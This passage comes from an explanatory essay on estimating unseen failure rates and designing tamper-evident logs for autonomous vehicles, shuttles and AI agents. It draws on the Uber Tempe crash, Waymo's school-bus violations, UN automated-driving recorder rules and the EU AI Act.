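where *N*<sub>1</sub> is the number of kinds seen once and *n* the number of encounters. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited Alan Turing with the idea.

To see why it works, remove one encounter from the record and ask whether its kind would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 3,999. The answer is yes for exactly 12 of the 4,000 encounters. More formally, if kind *i* has probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, the expected number of kinds seen exactly once is

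*n* Σ *p<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*)<sup>*n* − 1</sup>.

Each term in the sum is the probability that kind *i* is absent from *n* − 1 encounters and then appears in the next. Dividing by *n* therefore gives the expected chance of a new kind after *n* − 1 encounters. For a large trial, this is practically the same as the chance after *n*. The method does not require knowing how many kinds exist.

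The count of 12 is subject to chance, and treating it as a Poisson count gives a margin of error from about 0.16% to 0.52%. At 0.3%, about 600 of the shuttle's 200,000 encounters a year would be of kinds that never occurred in the trial. Most might be harmless, but if the shuttle failed in a tenth of them, they would add 3 failures per 10,000 encounters, three times the claimed bound.

The estimate assumes that future encounters come independently from the same mixture as those in the trial. Like the rule of three, it is therefore unreliable for other seasons if the trial ran only in summer. If the encounters are simulated, it estimates only what remains unseen in the simulator. It also depends on how engineers define a kind of encounter. If they treat every encounter as unique, the estimate is 100%, and if they sort encounters only by day and night, it is zero. If an engineer sees a patient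 in foil and records "person on foot", the record won't show that the encounter was of a new kind. The developer therefore needs fixed rules for sorting encounters, and people who notice what doesn't fit those rules.

### The heavy-tail objection

Testing is less reassuring when fixing each surprise engineers find doesn't noticeably reduce the risk. Koopman's 2018 talk compares two cases in which a car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles and its developer tests it for a billion miles.

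| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between surprises of one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Share of kinds seen in testing | Practically all, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises after fixing those seen | Much longer, with luck | 1.01 million |

The second case is a *heavy tail*, in which each kind of rare event is very unlikely but there are so many kinds that together they matter. Finding and fixing half of the 100,000 kinds would take about 69 billion miles of testing, or more than 300 years at Waymo's current 4 million miles a week. His blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that simply repeating a cycle of driving, failing and fixing might never make the vehicles acceptably safe.

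The Good-Turing estimate works well in both cases. In the first, almost no kind of surprise would have appeared exactly once after a billion miles, so the estimated rate of new surprises would be close to zero. In the second, about 990 of the thousand or so surprises would be the only one of their kind, and the estimate would correctly be one new surprise per 1.01 million miles. A developer can therefore estimate how often new surprises will occur even when the tail is heavy, but the heavy tail makes that rate hard to reduce, and the estimate cannot predict how severe the next surprise will be.

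How much testing helps depends largely on whether one fix deals with many related surprises. Suppose the 100,000 kinds belong to 1,000 families of 100, and fixing one member fixes the whole family. A billion miles would then reveal about 63% of the families, and fixing those would raise the distance between surprises to 2.7 million miles. For the shuttle, a rule for foil blankets fixes only one kind. Adding a second type of sensor that doesn't depend on reflected laser light might also deal with mirrors, wet raincoats and anything else that scatters the beam.

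How heavy the real tail is remains uncertain. Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide. In the later essay he is more pessimistic and thinks the industry probably won't solve the problem through training in the foreseeable future. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, also treat the seemingly endless supply of improbable events as a critical obstacle to matching human safety. However, the total risk can be low even if the tail is heavy. Waymo's record of fewer injury crashes than human drivers is evidence about that total, including whatever surprises its cars have met. It doesn't show how much further the company can reduce the risk by fixing surprises one at a time.

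### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Uber's software was driving the car, a modified Volvo, at about 44 miles per hour, with a safety driver at the wheel to take over if necessary.

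The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. Once braking reached the software's deceleration limit of 7 metres per second squared, the car needed about 28 metres to stop. The software did not brake for her because it never identified her as a pedestrian and kept changing its classification.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
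|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately along the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
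| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the software changed its classification of the woman, it ignored her previous positions when predicting where she would go, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was moving across the road. It assumed that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would travel along it and that unknown objects would stay where they were. It did not assume by default that pedestrians away from a crosswalk were trying to cross, although it could predict this from their movement if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

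The software determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to suppress braking for one second in an emergency, to avoid extreme manoeuvres after false alarms, and it did not alert the driver during that second. When that second ended, the software could not avoid the collision within its braking limits. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact, so it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was in control.

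The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the safety driver's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of its drivers among the contributing factors. An attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

Uber knew that pedestrians cross between junctions. Its trainers used motorised dummies to prepare safety drivers for such crossings, and drivers told investigators that they encountered them in service, "routinely" according to one passage of NTSB's report and "occasionally" according to another. NTSB concluded that the company should have anticipated the risk. In the terms of ISO 21448 this was a known hazard, but Uber had not included such crossings in the software's model of pedestrian behaviour.

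Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash. By the rule of three, 50,000 trips without a death would support an upper bound of about one death per 17,000 trips. That bound would apply to the software combined with an attentive safety driver. The trips could have been uneventful even if the software had mishandled every jaywalker, as long as the drivers always intervened. Field trials expose such a weakness only if someone examines the interventions and works out what the car would have done without them.

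The operational design domain (ODD) did not prevent the crash either. Uber limited its tests to mapped routes, speeds of up to 45 miles per hour and weather without heavy rain or snow, and the car was within all of these limits. After the crash, Uber confined testing to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles per hour, with two people in each car.

Uber's engineers added crossing between junctions to the list of things a pedestrian might do, which corrects that omission. They also made the software keep an object's past positions when it reclassified the object, and stop suppressing emergency braking. Those two changes should help with many objects that the software cannot identify. In Uber's simulation of the crash with the new software, the car braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the woman. This is useful evidence that the changes work in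 this case, but the engineers knew about the case when they made them.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's fleet had by then driven more than 100 million miles, and NHTSA judged that similar incidents had probably happened before. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 23 violations by Waymo cars by late January. None of the Austin incidents involved a collision.

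School buses with their stop arms out are common on American roads, and Waymo had evidently modelled them, but it may not have modelled some of their light patterns. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reports the company's explanation that a software issue could let a car slow or stop for a bus and then drive on. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo also met with the Austin school district in December to review the collection of data on "various light patterns and conditions".

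The fault may instead have arrived with an update. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that the recall covers software from the 20 August 2025 release until just before the 5 November release. If the August release introduced the fault, any earlier tests with school buses were run on different software. Blad's figure of nine violations in Atlanta since May could help show whether it did, but only if each violation were dated. Schools in Texas also return in August, so a rise in Austin's count that month could reflect either a new fault or an old one that had rarely shown over the summer, when few school buses were running.

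In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's chief safety officer said the fleet handled "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country. If that means 2,000 to 9,000 a week, the 23 known failures in about 20 weeks amount to between 1 in 1,700 and 1 in 7,800 encounters. The true rate would be higher, because the 23 exclude failures in other cities and any that the bus cameras missed. Failures at such a rate should appear within several thousand varied tests with buses. The case therefore looks more like inadequate testing of a listed condition than a condition nobody had modelled, but confirming this would require Waymo's test records from before August.

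Waymo finished updating the affected cars on 17 November 2025. NHTSA opened a new query in November 2026, and its *Effectiveness of recall remedy for Waymo AVs passing stopped school buses* states that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update. The update clearly did not end the problem, but it may have reduced it. Schools were open for about three months between the August release and the update, and for about eight months afterwards. At a constant monthly rate, nearly three quarters of the incidents would have happened after the update, and Waymo's mileage was also growing. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which is encouraging, though a car can pass a bus without anyone issuing a citation.

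In his essay, Koopman cites the school buses as a sign that retraining may fail to correct even a known problem. He speculates that systems trained end to end, from sensor data to driving decisions, may be harder to correct, but says the reason is not yet clear.

At least one later incident had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes how a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus on 12 January and asked a remote assistant whether the bus was "a school bus with active signals". The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. The software had asked for help when it was uncertain, as an anomaly detector should make it do, so a test of the driving software alone would have counted this as a success. To estimate the failure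 rate of the whole service, Waymo must also measure how often its assistants answer wrongly.

### The San Francisco power cut

In December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Many Waymo cars blocked streets, and the company temporarily suspended its service, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. Lung and Carlson say the cars froze because they could not handle the lack of traffic lights.

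A single dead traffic light is an obvious condition to test. In Yoshida's *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Koopman calls the ability to stop at one "table stakes", then asks what happens if all the lights go out. If 98% of cars handle a dead light correctly and a fleet of 1,000 meets dead lights at the same time, 20 cars will still be in trouble. Failures that testers treat as independent would then occur together, perhaps on the roads that ambulances need.

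Cars may also compete for help. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars that each need 30 seconds of remote assistance once an hour, eight or nine assistants are busy on average. If a power cut makes every car ask once every five minutes, the company needs 100. A developer could test one car at a dead traffic light thousands of times without discovering this, because no other cars would be asking for help during the tests. Public reports don't establish whether Waymo had modelled a citywide failure. If it had tested only individual cars, it had listed dead traffic lights as a condition but had not modelled many cars asking for help at once.

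## What a log must record

Suppose the shuttle hits a patient in a foil blanket. The operator thinks the lidar received no usable signal. The patient's lawyer suspects that the software discarded a signal, while the lidar's supplier blames slow brakes. All three explanations are consistent with the shuttle's failure to stop. To decide between them, investigators need a record of what passed between the sensor, the software and the brakes. Engineers had to choose what to record before anyone had considered foil blankets.

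*The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposes that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which would continuously record sensor data and the robot's internal status. It argues that investigators would need this record to discover how and why a robot caused an accident, and so who was responsible. SAE's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), an engineering guideline, adds that without a human driver, the automated system may be the only witness to a collision. A UN framework document that Doherty (2021) quotes similarly says that vehicle recorders should allow investigators to establish the cause of a crash and the status of both the system and the driver.

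### Fields that answer an investigator's questions

A developer can work out what a log must record from the questions investigators will ask, most of which came up in the incidents described earlier.

| Question | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What did the system sense? | Sensor data, or at least the objects detected and their positions | Whether the lidar received any signal from the foil |
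| What did it decide? | Classifications, predictions, the chosen action and any rule that blocked an action | Uber's software suppressed braking for one second |
| What did it do? | Commands to the brakes and motors, and the measured response | Whether the shuttle's software or its brakes were late |
| Which software was running? | Versions of the program, model, settings and maps | Whether Waymo's August release introduced the school bus fault |
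| Who or what was in control? | Operating mode and each change of mode | Uber had disabled Volvo's emergency braking |
| What did people do? | Use of the controls, keystrokes and remote instructions | How quickly the technician in Tyler corrected the mode |
| Who received a warning? | Each alarm, its recipient and the response | Uber's software gave no alert during the second without braking |
| Was the system inside its ODD? | The system's own judgement and the measurements behind it | Whether drizzle had put the shuttle outside its ODD |
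| In what order did things happen? | Times from synchronised clocks | Whether braking began before or after detection |

A log must record commands and responses as separate entries. If it shows only that the shuttle slowed down late, the cause could be a late command or a weak brake. If it shows a braking command 1.2 seconds before impact and no change in wheel speed until 0.4 seconds before impact, the brakes need examining.

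ODD status needs supporting measurements for a similar reason. An entry that reads "inside ODD" is the software's own classification, which may be part of the fault. A rainfall reading, such as 3 millimetres an hour, lets an outsider compare the conditions with the developer's stated limit.

For alarms, the log should distinguish between sending a message, displaying it and receiving an acknowledgement. Waymo's remote assistant in Michigan wrongly answered "No" to the question about the school bus. Investigators would need the images the assistant saw to tell whether that answer was careless or was reasonable given a poor picture.

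A log of timed keystrokes could have shortened the Therac-25 investigation. With a log from the first accident in Tyler, the physicist and AECL's engineers would have known the sequence and speed of the operator's keystrokes three weeks earlier, before the second patient received a fatal dose.

The log of an AI agent that uses software tools needs the same kinds of entry. The agent's inputs include its instructions, any documents it retrieves and the result of each command. The log should also show which accounts and permissions the agent used. If the agent writes out its reasoning, the operator should keep that text too, but investigators should treat it as another output, because it may not describe the computation that produced the command.

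Some systems turn sensor data into steering commands without labelling objects, so they have no classification to record. The operator of such a system has to save enough of the inputs for engineers to run the model again. Any log should also distinguish between kinds of failure, because the total number of failures alone can mislead an assessor.

### Clocks and recording rates

Differences between clocks can make events appear in the wrong order in a log. If the lidar's computer records a detection at 10:14:07.2 and the brake controller records braking at 10:14:07.0, the detection may still have come first. When each clock may be wrong by up to *e* seconds, investigators can be sure of the order only if the two times differ by more than 2*e*. A clock that runs fast by 20 parts per million, which is ordinary for cheap electronics, gains about 0.7 seconds in a ten-hour shift. The shuttle's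 computers therefore need to synchronise their clocks regularly, and the log should record each correction, because setting a clock back can make later events look earlier.

A recorder that samples too slowly can also lose the order of events. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, a UN working group considered this problem when revising its rules for crash recorders in March 2026, and adopted ten samples a second instead of two. Industry had objected to the burden, but regulators wanted the detail to reconstruct accidents.

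The crash in Tempe shows why the extra samples matter. At 44 miles per hour, Uber's car travelled about 10 metres in half a second and 2 metres in a tenth. Its software classified the woman as a stationary bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact and as a moving one 2.5 seconds before. A log sampled twice a second has only a one in five chance of recording a state that lasts a tenth of a second. It's better to log a decision whenever it changes than to sample it at any fixed rate.

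### Replaying an event

*Replay* means running the same software again on the recorded inputs, so that engineers can examine steps that the log omitted. They need the exact program and model, the settings, every input with its arrival time, similar hardware, and the software's internal state at the start of the recording. If a recording begins seven seconds before a collision, the software may already have been tracking the patient for ten seconds. Replay from a blank state would start a new track and might produce a different prediction.

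Even with all of this, the software may not repeat what it did. Language models usually choose each word at random, according to probabilities they calculate. Engineers can repeat the choices if they have recorded the random numbers. But a company that rents a model may have no access to those numbers, and the provider may have withdrawn the model.

Rounding can cause differences without any deliberate randomness. In the single-precision arithmetic that many models use, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so

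(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0,

while

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1.

A processor that adds numbers in parallel may add them in a different order on each run, which normally changes the result only slightly. But if the software treats an object as a person only when its score is at least 0.5, a score of 0.4999999 on one run and 0.5000001 on the next leads to different decisions, and everything afterwards can diverge. Differences in timing between parts of a program have a similar effect, as they did in the Therac-25.

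The log must contain the decisions made at the time as well as the inputs. If it has only the inputs, engineers can replay them many times and count the outcomes. If the shuttle misses the patient in 30 of 100 replays, the exact interval for the probability of a miss is 21% to 40%. A miss is then a plausible explanation, but the replays cannot establish that it happened on the day. If the shuttle instead detects the patient in all of 300 replays, the probability of a miss is below about 1% by the rule of three, and an operator's claim that the software missed the patient is hard to support.

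It is also hard to use replay to work out what would have happened if the software had acted differently. If the replayed software brakes where the original did not, the shuttle would be in a different place, and the recorded sensor data would no longer match its position. From then on engineers need a simulator, which introduces its own errors. Uber made a claim about what would have happened when it said its revised software would have avoided the woman in Tempe.

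### Triggers and the failures they miss

A continuous recorder saves data the whole time the system is running, while a triggered recorder saves data only around certain events. Crash recorders in conventional cars use triggers. UN Regulation No. 160 describes such a recorder as capturing data in a temporary memory that it keeps updating. When an event such as a sudden change in speed sets off the trigger, the recorder moves the last few seconds of data into permanent storage.

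Triggers save a great deal of storage space. If the shuttle's sensors together produce 1 gigabyte (GB) a second, a 14-second clip takes 14 GB, while a ten-hour shift takes 36,000 GB. With the clip, engineers also don't have to search through ten hours of uneventful driving.

The designer of an event-triggered recorder has to decide in advance what counts as an event, and the chosen trigger can miss serious accidents. A common threshold for crash recorders is a change in speed of 8 kilometres per hour within 150 milliseconds, which suits collisions between cars. But if a two-tonne shuttle travelling at 10 kilometres per hour hits a 70-kilogram patient and carries the patient along, it slows by only about 0.3 kilometres per hour. The shuttle would have to be travelling at about 240 kilometres per hour to trigger the recorder. A pressure sensor in the bumper would detect the collision, but the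 designer would have to anticipate the problem to include one.

Designers can also try to record near misses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a *time-to-collision* trigger for automated vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*. Time to collision is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the vehicle is approaching it, so a shuttle moving at 3 metres per second has two seconds left when a person is 6 metres away. A trigger set at two seconds would record many useful near misses. But if the calculation uses the objects that the software has detected, the trigger won't record a near miss with anything the software fails to detect, such as a patient in foil.

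A recorder that saves data only when a trigger fires will miss failures that don't set off the trigger. On the Therac-25, a recorder set to save data whenever the machine measured an overdose would have saved nothing in Hamilton, where the console displayed "no dose". A recorder triggered by collisions would have saved no data on the 23 school bus violations in Austin, since none involved a collision. The school district had other evidence from cameras on its buses.

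One reply is to use many broad triggers, such as any hard braking or any intervention by a person, but the vehicle industry is concerned about false alarms. *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), a paper for the UN groups from the carmakers' association OICA and the parts suppliers' association CLEPA, says that sudden deceleration is too sensitive a trigger for storing data over several months. The associations also considered a vehicle's last stop and the activation of safety systems unreliable signs of a crash, and preferred to combine collision detection with a signal from the airbag system or a new independent trigger.

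The associations have a point if storage is small, because a week of hard stops could overwrite the one recording that matters. But false alarms are less of a nuisance for finding unmodelled failures than for recording crashes. Each one saves a recording of ordinary operation that would otherwise be lost, and some of these recordings may contain a failure nobody was looking for.

### Buffers, samples and low-rate logs

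An operator can keep such pieces deliberately. The simplest way is to enlarge the *rolling buffer*, the temporary memory in which new data replace the oldest, and let people save its contents. A 4 TB buffer would hold the last 67 minutes of the shuttle's full data. A nurse who saw the shuttle brush against a patient could then save the lidar data by pressing a button within the hour. If nobody knew of the contact until the patient mentioned a bruise that evening, the data would already have been overwritten, unless the buffer could hold the whole shift's 36 TB.

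Random samples don't depend on anyone noticing. Foil blankets would cause about 100 failures among the shuttle's 200,000 encounters a year. If the operator saved full data for a random fraction *s* of its operating time, the chance of recording at least one of *k* failures would be about

1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

Saving clips from a random 1% of the time would give a 63% chance of catching at least one of the 100, and saving 3% would give a 95% chance. The clips must be chosen by time, because choosing from detected encounters would leave out every patient in foil. Somebody must also review the clips and spot the failure. Random sampling is little help in investigating a particular accident, since a 3% sample has only a 3% chance of containing it.

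A *low-rate continuous log* covers every accident, but in less detail. At 1 megabyte (MB) a second, or 36 GB over a ten-hour shift, it can record position, speed, mode, versions, detected objects, decisions, commands and alarms, but not raw lidar data or video.

The table compares storage for one shuttle running ten hours a day, with six months counted as 183 days.

| What the operator keeps | Data per day | Data in six months |
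|---|---|---|
| Low-rate log at 1 MB/s | 36 GB | 6.6 TB |
| Ten triggered clips of 14 seconds at 1 GB/s | 140 GB | 26 TB |
| Random 3% of operation at 1 GB/s | 1.1 TB | 198 TB |
| Everything at 1 GB/s | 36 TB | 6,600 TB |

These methods work best together. After the collision with the patient in foil, the low-rate log would show that the software detected nobody and sent no command to brake, so the brakes were not at fault. It would not show whether the lidar had received a signal, but the rolling buffer would if someone saved it in time. In this case, the buffer would contain a few scattered returns that the software had discarded as noise. The lawyer's suspicion would then be correct, although the operator could fairly add that the foil had reflected most of the light away from the lidar.

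### The UN rules for automated vehicles

In June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that vehicles must carry a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) to make safety-relevant data available for oversight. An earlier UN regulation required one for automated lane keeping.

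The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July of a draft regulation, provisionally numbered 185, that will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months. It could therefore enter into force at the end of January 2027. UN News expected the rules to take effect sooner, in about a month.

A parallel Global Technical Regulation serves countries with different approval systems, including the United States, but does not bind their manufacturers directly. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to begin its own process for adopting some or all of it, and that a country that cannot do so must explain why in writing.

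The rules require both an event log and more detailed recordings around triggers such as collisions. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* summarises the guidance that the working groups later moved to an annex of the regulation. The system must log the time of events such as switching automation on or off, leaving the ODD and falling back to a safer state. Around a trigger, it must also record a series of measurements of the vehicle's motion and information from its sensors. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes an April amendment that made images mandatory from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after.

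A seven-second window would have covered the critical part of the Tempe crash. Uber's radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, so images would have begun 1.4 seconds earlier. The rules look weaker for the shuttle and the foil blanket. The software would stay switched on, classify conditions as within its ODD and not trigger a fallback, so none of those listed events would occur. The vehicle would save data only if it detected the collision.

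Whether a log must record near misses is unsettled. TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, from a British transport research company, describes the challenge as finding a set of data that explains near misses and emergency manoeuvres as well as collisions. The UN working group left near misses to a second phase, and in its notes from March 2026 it asks for clarification of what a near miss is and what recording them would contribute to safety. That caution is understandable, since a near miss is much harder to define than a collision, but for now the rules favour recording failures that have already hurt someone.

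The draft in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would make data retrievable through an electronic interface that follows a public standard, whether the data are in the vehicle or elsewhere. This should prevent a manufacturer from being the only company with equipment that can read the data. In February, GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026) reported agreement on wording for power and communication failures but not on fire-resistant storage. A copy outside the vehicle would survive a fire if the vehicle had sent it before the fire reached the recorder.

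According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working party on automated vehicles has agreed that the recorder's main purpose is not to establish liability, although others may use its data for that. The record may therefore omit something a court needs, such as who designed a faulty setting.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires "high-risk" AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after sale and supervise its use. The article specifies minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

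The Act separates the ability to log from the duty to keep logs. Article 19 requires providers to keep automatically generated logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 gives *deployers*, the organisations that use the systems, a similar duty.

After this year's delay, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as software that ranks emergency patients. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I. They do not apply directly to cars, which the Act leaves to the EU's vehicle-approval laws.

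Six months may be too short. By AECL's account, it heard of the first Therac-25 overdose about nine months afterwards, when a six-month log would have deleted the relevant entries. An operator can reduce this risk by suspending deletion as soon as anyone complains, but people may recognise an injury late, as with the burn in Yakima. Keeping the low-rate log for longer would take little storage. Two years of it would take about 26 TB for the shuttle, less than one shift of full-rate logging.

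Two technical standards are meant to fill in the details. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on AI system logging, and prEN 18229-1 is a European draft that refers to it. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported on 5 June that neither was finished, with ISO/IEC 24970 at the final draft stage and prEN 18229-1 at the public enquiry stage. Once the European standard has official status under the Act, companies that follow it can be presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

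VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an overview by a German engineering association, describes an earlier draft of the international standard. The draft called for logging during routine operation, when automated monitoring runs a check, and when a person intervenes. Entries would include error codes, severity, failed operations, retries, fallbacks, notifications to users and escalation to others, with times and component identifiers. An investigator could use these entries to answer several questions about alarms and human actions.

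Much of the list, however, concerns errors that the system detects. The shuttle produces no error code when it drives towards a patient it hasn't detected, and the underdose displayed by the Therac-25 was itself wrong. The requirement to log routine operation could cover such cases, but the draft sets no fixed format and lets developers choose the relevant events as part of managing risk. Developers are unlikely to choose events that would reveal a condition they have never thought of. They should therefore log some routine data whether or not their risk analysis calls for it.

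### Privacy, cost and trade secrets

Video from a hospital shuttle shows who was a patient there, and sometimes what was wrong with them. In six months the shuttle has about 100,000 encounters with people, and even the 3% random sample would contain roughly 3,000 of them. Few patients would expect the operator to keep those images.

The EUR-Lex text of Regulation No. 160, which covers conventional crash recorders, excludes the vehicle's identification number, its location, information about the driver and the date and time of the event. Someone who obtains only this data learns very little about the driver. But an investigator can't tell from the record alone which vehicle or crash it describes, and nobody could compare it with a remote assistant's messages. The UN's draft guidance for automated vehicles is less strict. It lets people read activation data on the vehicle's display but restricts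 access to the activation times where data protection requires it.

Operators can keep different records for different periods. They could delete randomly sampled video clips once reviewers have checked them, perhaps after 30 days, and keep the low-rate log for two years, with people recorded as positions rather than pictures. Blurring faces is usually harmless, but blurring a whole person might erase the foil. If a clip contains an incident, the operator needs to keep the original under restricted access. VDE reports that the draft logging standard would limit who can read, write or delete logs, and would give third parties access only if they can store the data securely and delete it when it is no longer needed.

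Cost is a good reason not to keep all the sensor data, but a poor reason to go without a basic log. If storage cost $20 per terabyte, storing six months of data per shuttle would cost about $130 for the low-rate log and about $130,000 for everything, before backups and transmission. Reviewing the data also costs money, but an operator can leave the low-rate log unread until something goes wrong.

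Companies also object to the burden of reporting. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers in the United States, told NHTSA that the UN rules could duplicate existing reports. It also said that detecting ambulances, one of the proposed signs of a serious incident, is technically difficult and prone to false alarms. These are fair criticisms of a duty to report every such event to a regulator, but they have less force against recording the events, because a false alarm in a log takes up some storage and nobody has to file a report.

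The Alliance also warned that the rules might endanger confidential business information. A competitor could learn something from a detailed record of how a car classifies objects and chooses its path. But most of the fields an investigator needs, such as the mode, the software version, the commands and the times of alarms, reveal little about how the software works. A company can share the more sensitive fields with investigators in confidence.

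Replay is harder to arrange because it requires the model, which may be the company's most valuable secret. The company could run the replay on its own computers while investigators watch and supply the recorded inputs. The investigators would still need a way to check that the model was the same one used on the day of the accident.

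## Showing that a log is complete and unaltered

The operator can record the model's *hash* in the log at the start of every shift. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 32 bytes. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows how to make two files with the same one. Investigators can hash the model that the company supplies for the replay and check that the result matches the log. A match is weak evidence, however, if the operator could have edited the log after the accident.

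Anyone who relies on a log assumes four things about it.

| Assumption | How it could be false for the shuttle | What can expose this |
|---|---|---|
| Every entry was true when written | The log reads "path clear" with a patient in the way | A separate measurement, such as site video |
| No event is missing | An emergency stop left no entry | Sequence numbers, heartbeats or a second record |
| Nobody changed an entry later | The operator altered the time of a braking command | Hash chains, erased keys and Merkle trees |
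| There is only one version | The regulator and the patient's lawyer received different logs | Comparing the hashes that each of them holds |

### Hash chains

In a *hash chain*, the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it:

*h*<sub>*j*</sub> = H(*h*<sub>*j*−1</sub>, entry *j*).

Suppose entry 500 shows that the shuttle's software sent a braking command 0.4 seconds before impact, and the operator changes this to 1.2 seconds to blame the brakes. The hash of entry 500 changes, so it no longer matches the one used to compute the hash of entry 501. *NovaFabric* (2026), a design for sealing the records of AI agents, traces the technique to Haber and Stornetta's work on timestamping documents.

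The operator can repair the chain by recalculating every hash from entry 500 onwards. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) reports a typical recording time of about 48 microseconds per entry on a single computer. At that speed, rebuilding a chain of a million entries would take less than a minute. The chain therefore reveals the operator's change only if somebody else already holds one of the later hashes.

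The newest entry, which may matter most after a collision, is also unprotected because no later hash depends on it. Bindschaedler and colleagues edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000, without repairing the hash chain. Checking the chain revealed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, but not the change to the last entry in either case.

### Keys that the recorder erases

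Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, protect old entries from someone who breaks into the recorder later. An earlier version of the paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, sets out the procedure. The recorder begins with a secret key *A*<sub>0</sub>, which it shares with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each entry, it uses the current key to calculate a *message authentication code* for the latest hash in the chain. Only someone with the key can produce this code. The recorder then replaces the key with its hash,

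*A*<sub>*j*+1</sub> = H(*A*<sub>*j*</sub>),

and erases the old key.

An intruder who takes over after entry 1,000 finds only the key for entry 1,001. To rewrite entry 500, the intruder would need the key *A*<sub>500</sub>, and nobody can run the hash function backwards to recover it. Cryptographers call this property *forward security*. The trusted machine can still derive every key from *A*<sub>0</sub> and check every code.

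The intruder can still delete entries but cannot forge replacements, so the trusted machine will notice the loss when it next receives the log. The recorder also writes a closing entry at the end of each log and then erases the final key, so that an intruder cannot cut off the end and claim that the log finished early. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes a flaw in one earlier system, which stored its codes in readable form beside the entries. An intruder could delete the most recent entries, restore an old code and leave a shorter log that passed the check. The paper's own system, Nitro, encrypts the codes it stores.

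Forward security helps an honest operator if an attacker gains control of the recorder. It is much less useful to the patient's lawyer, because the operator controlled the recorder from the start and may have kept a copy of the first key, *A*<sub>0</sub>. With that copy, the operator could rewrite the whole log and produce a valid code for every entry. To rule this out in a disputed accident, someone outside the company would have to supply the first key and make sure that the company could not read it.

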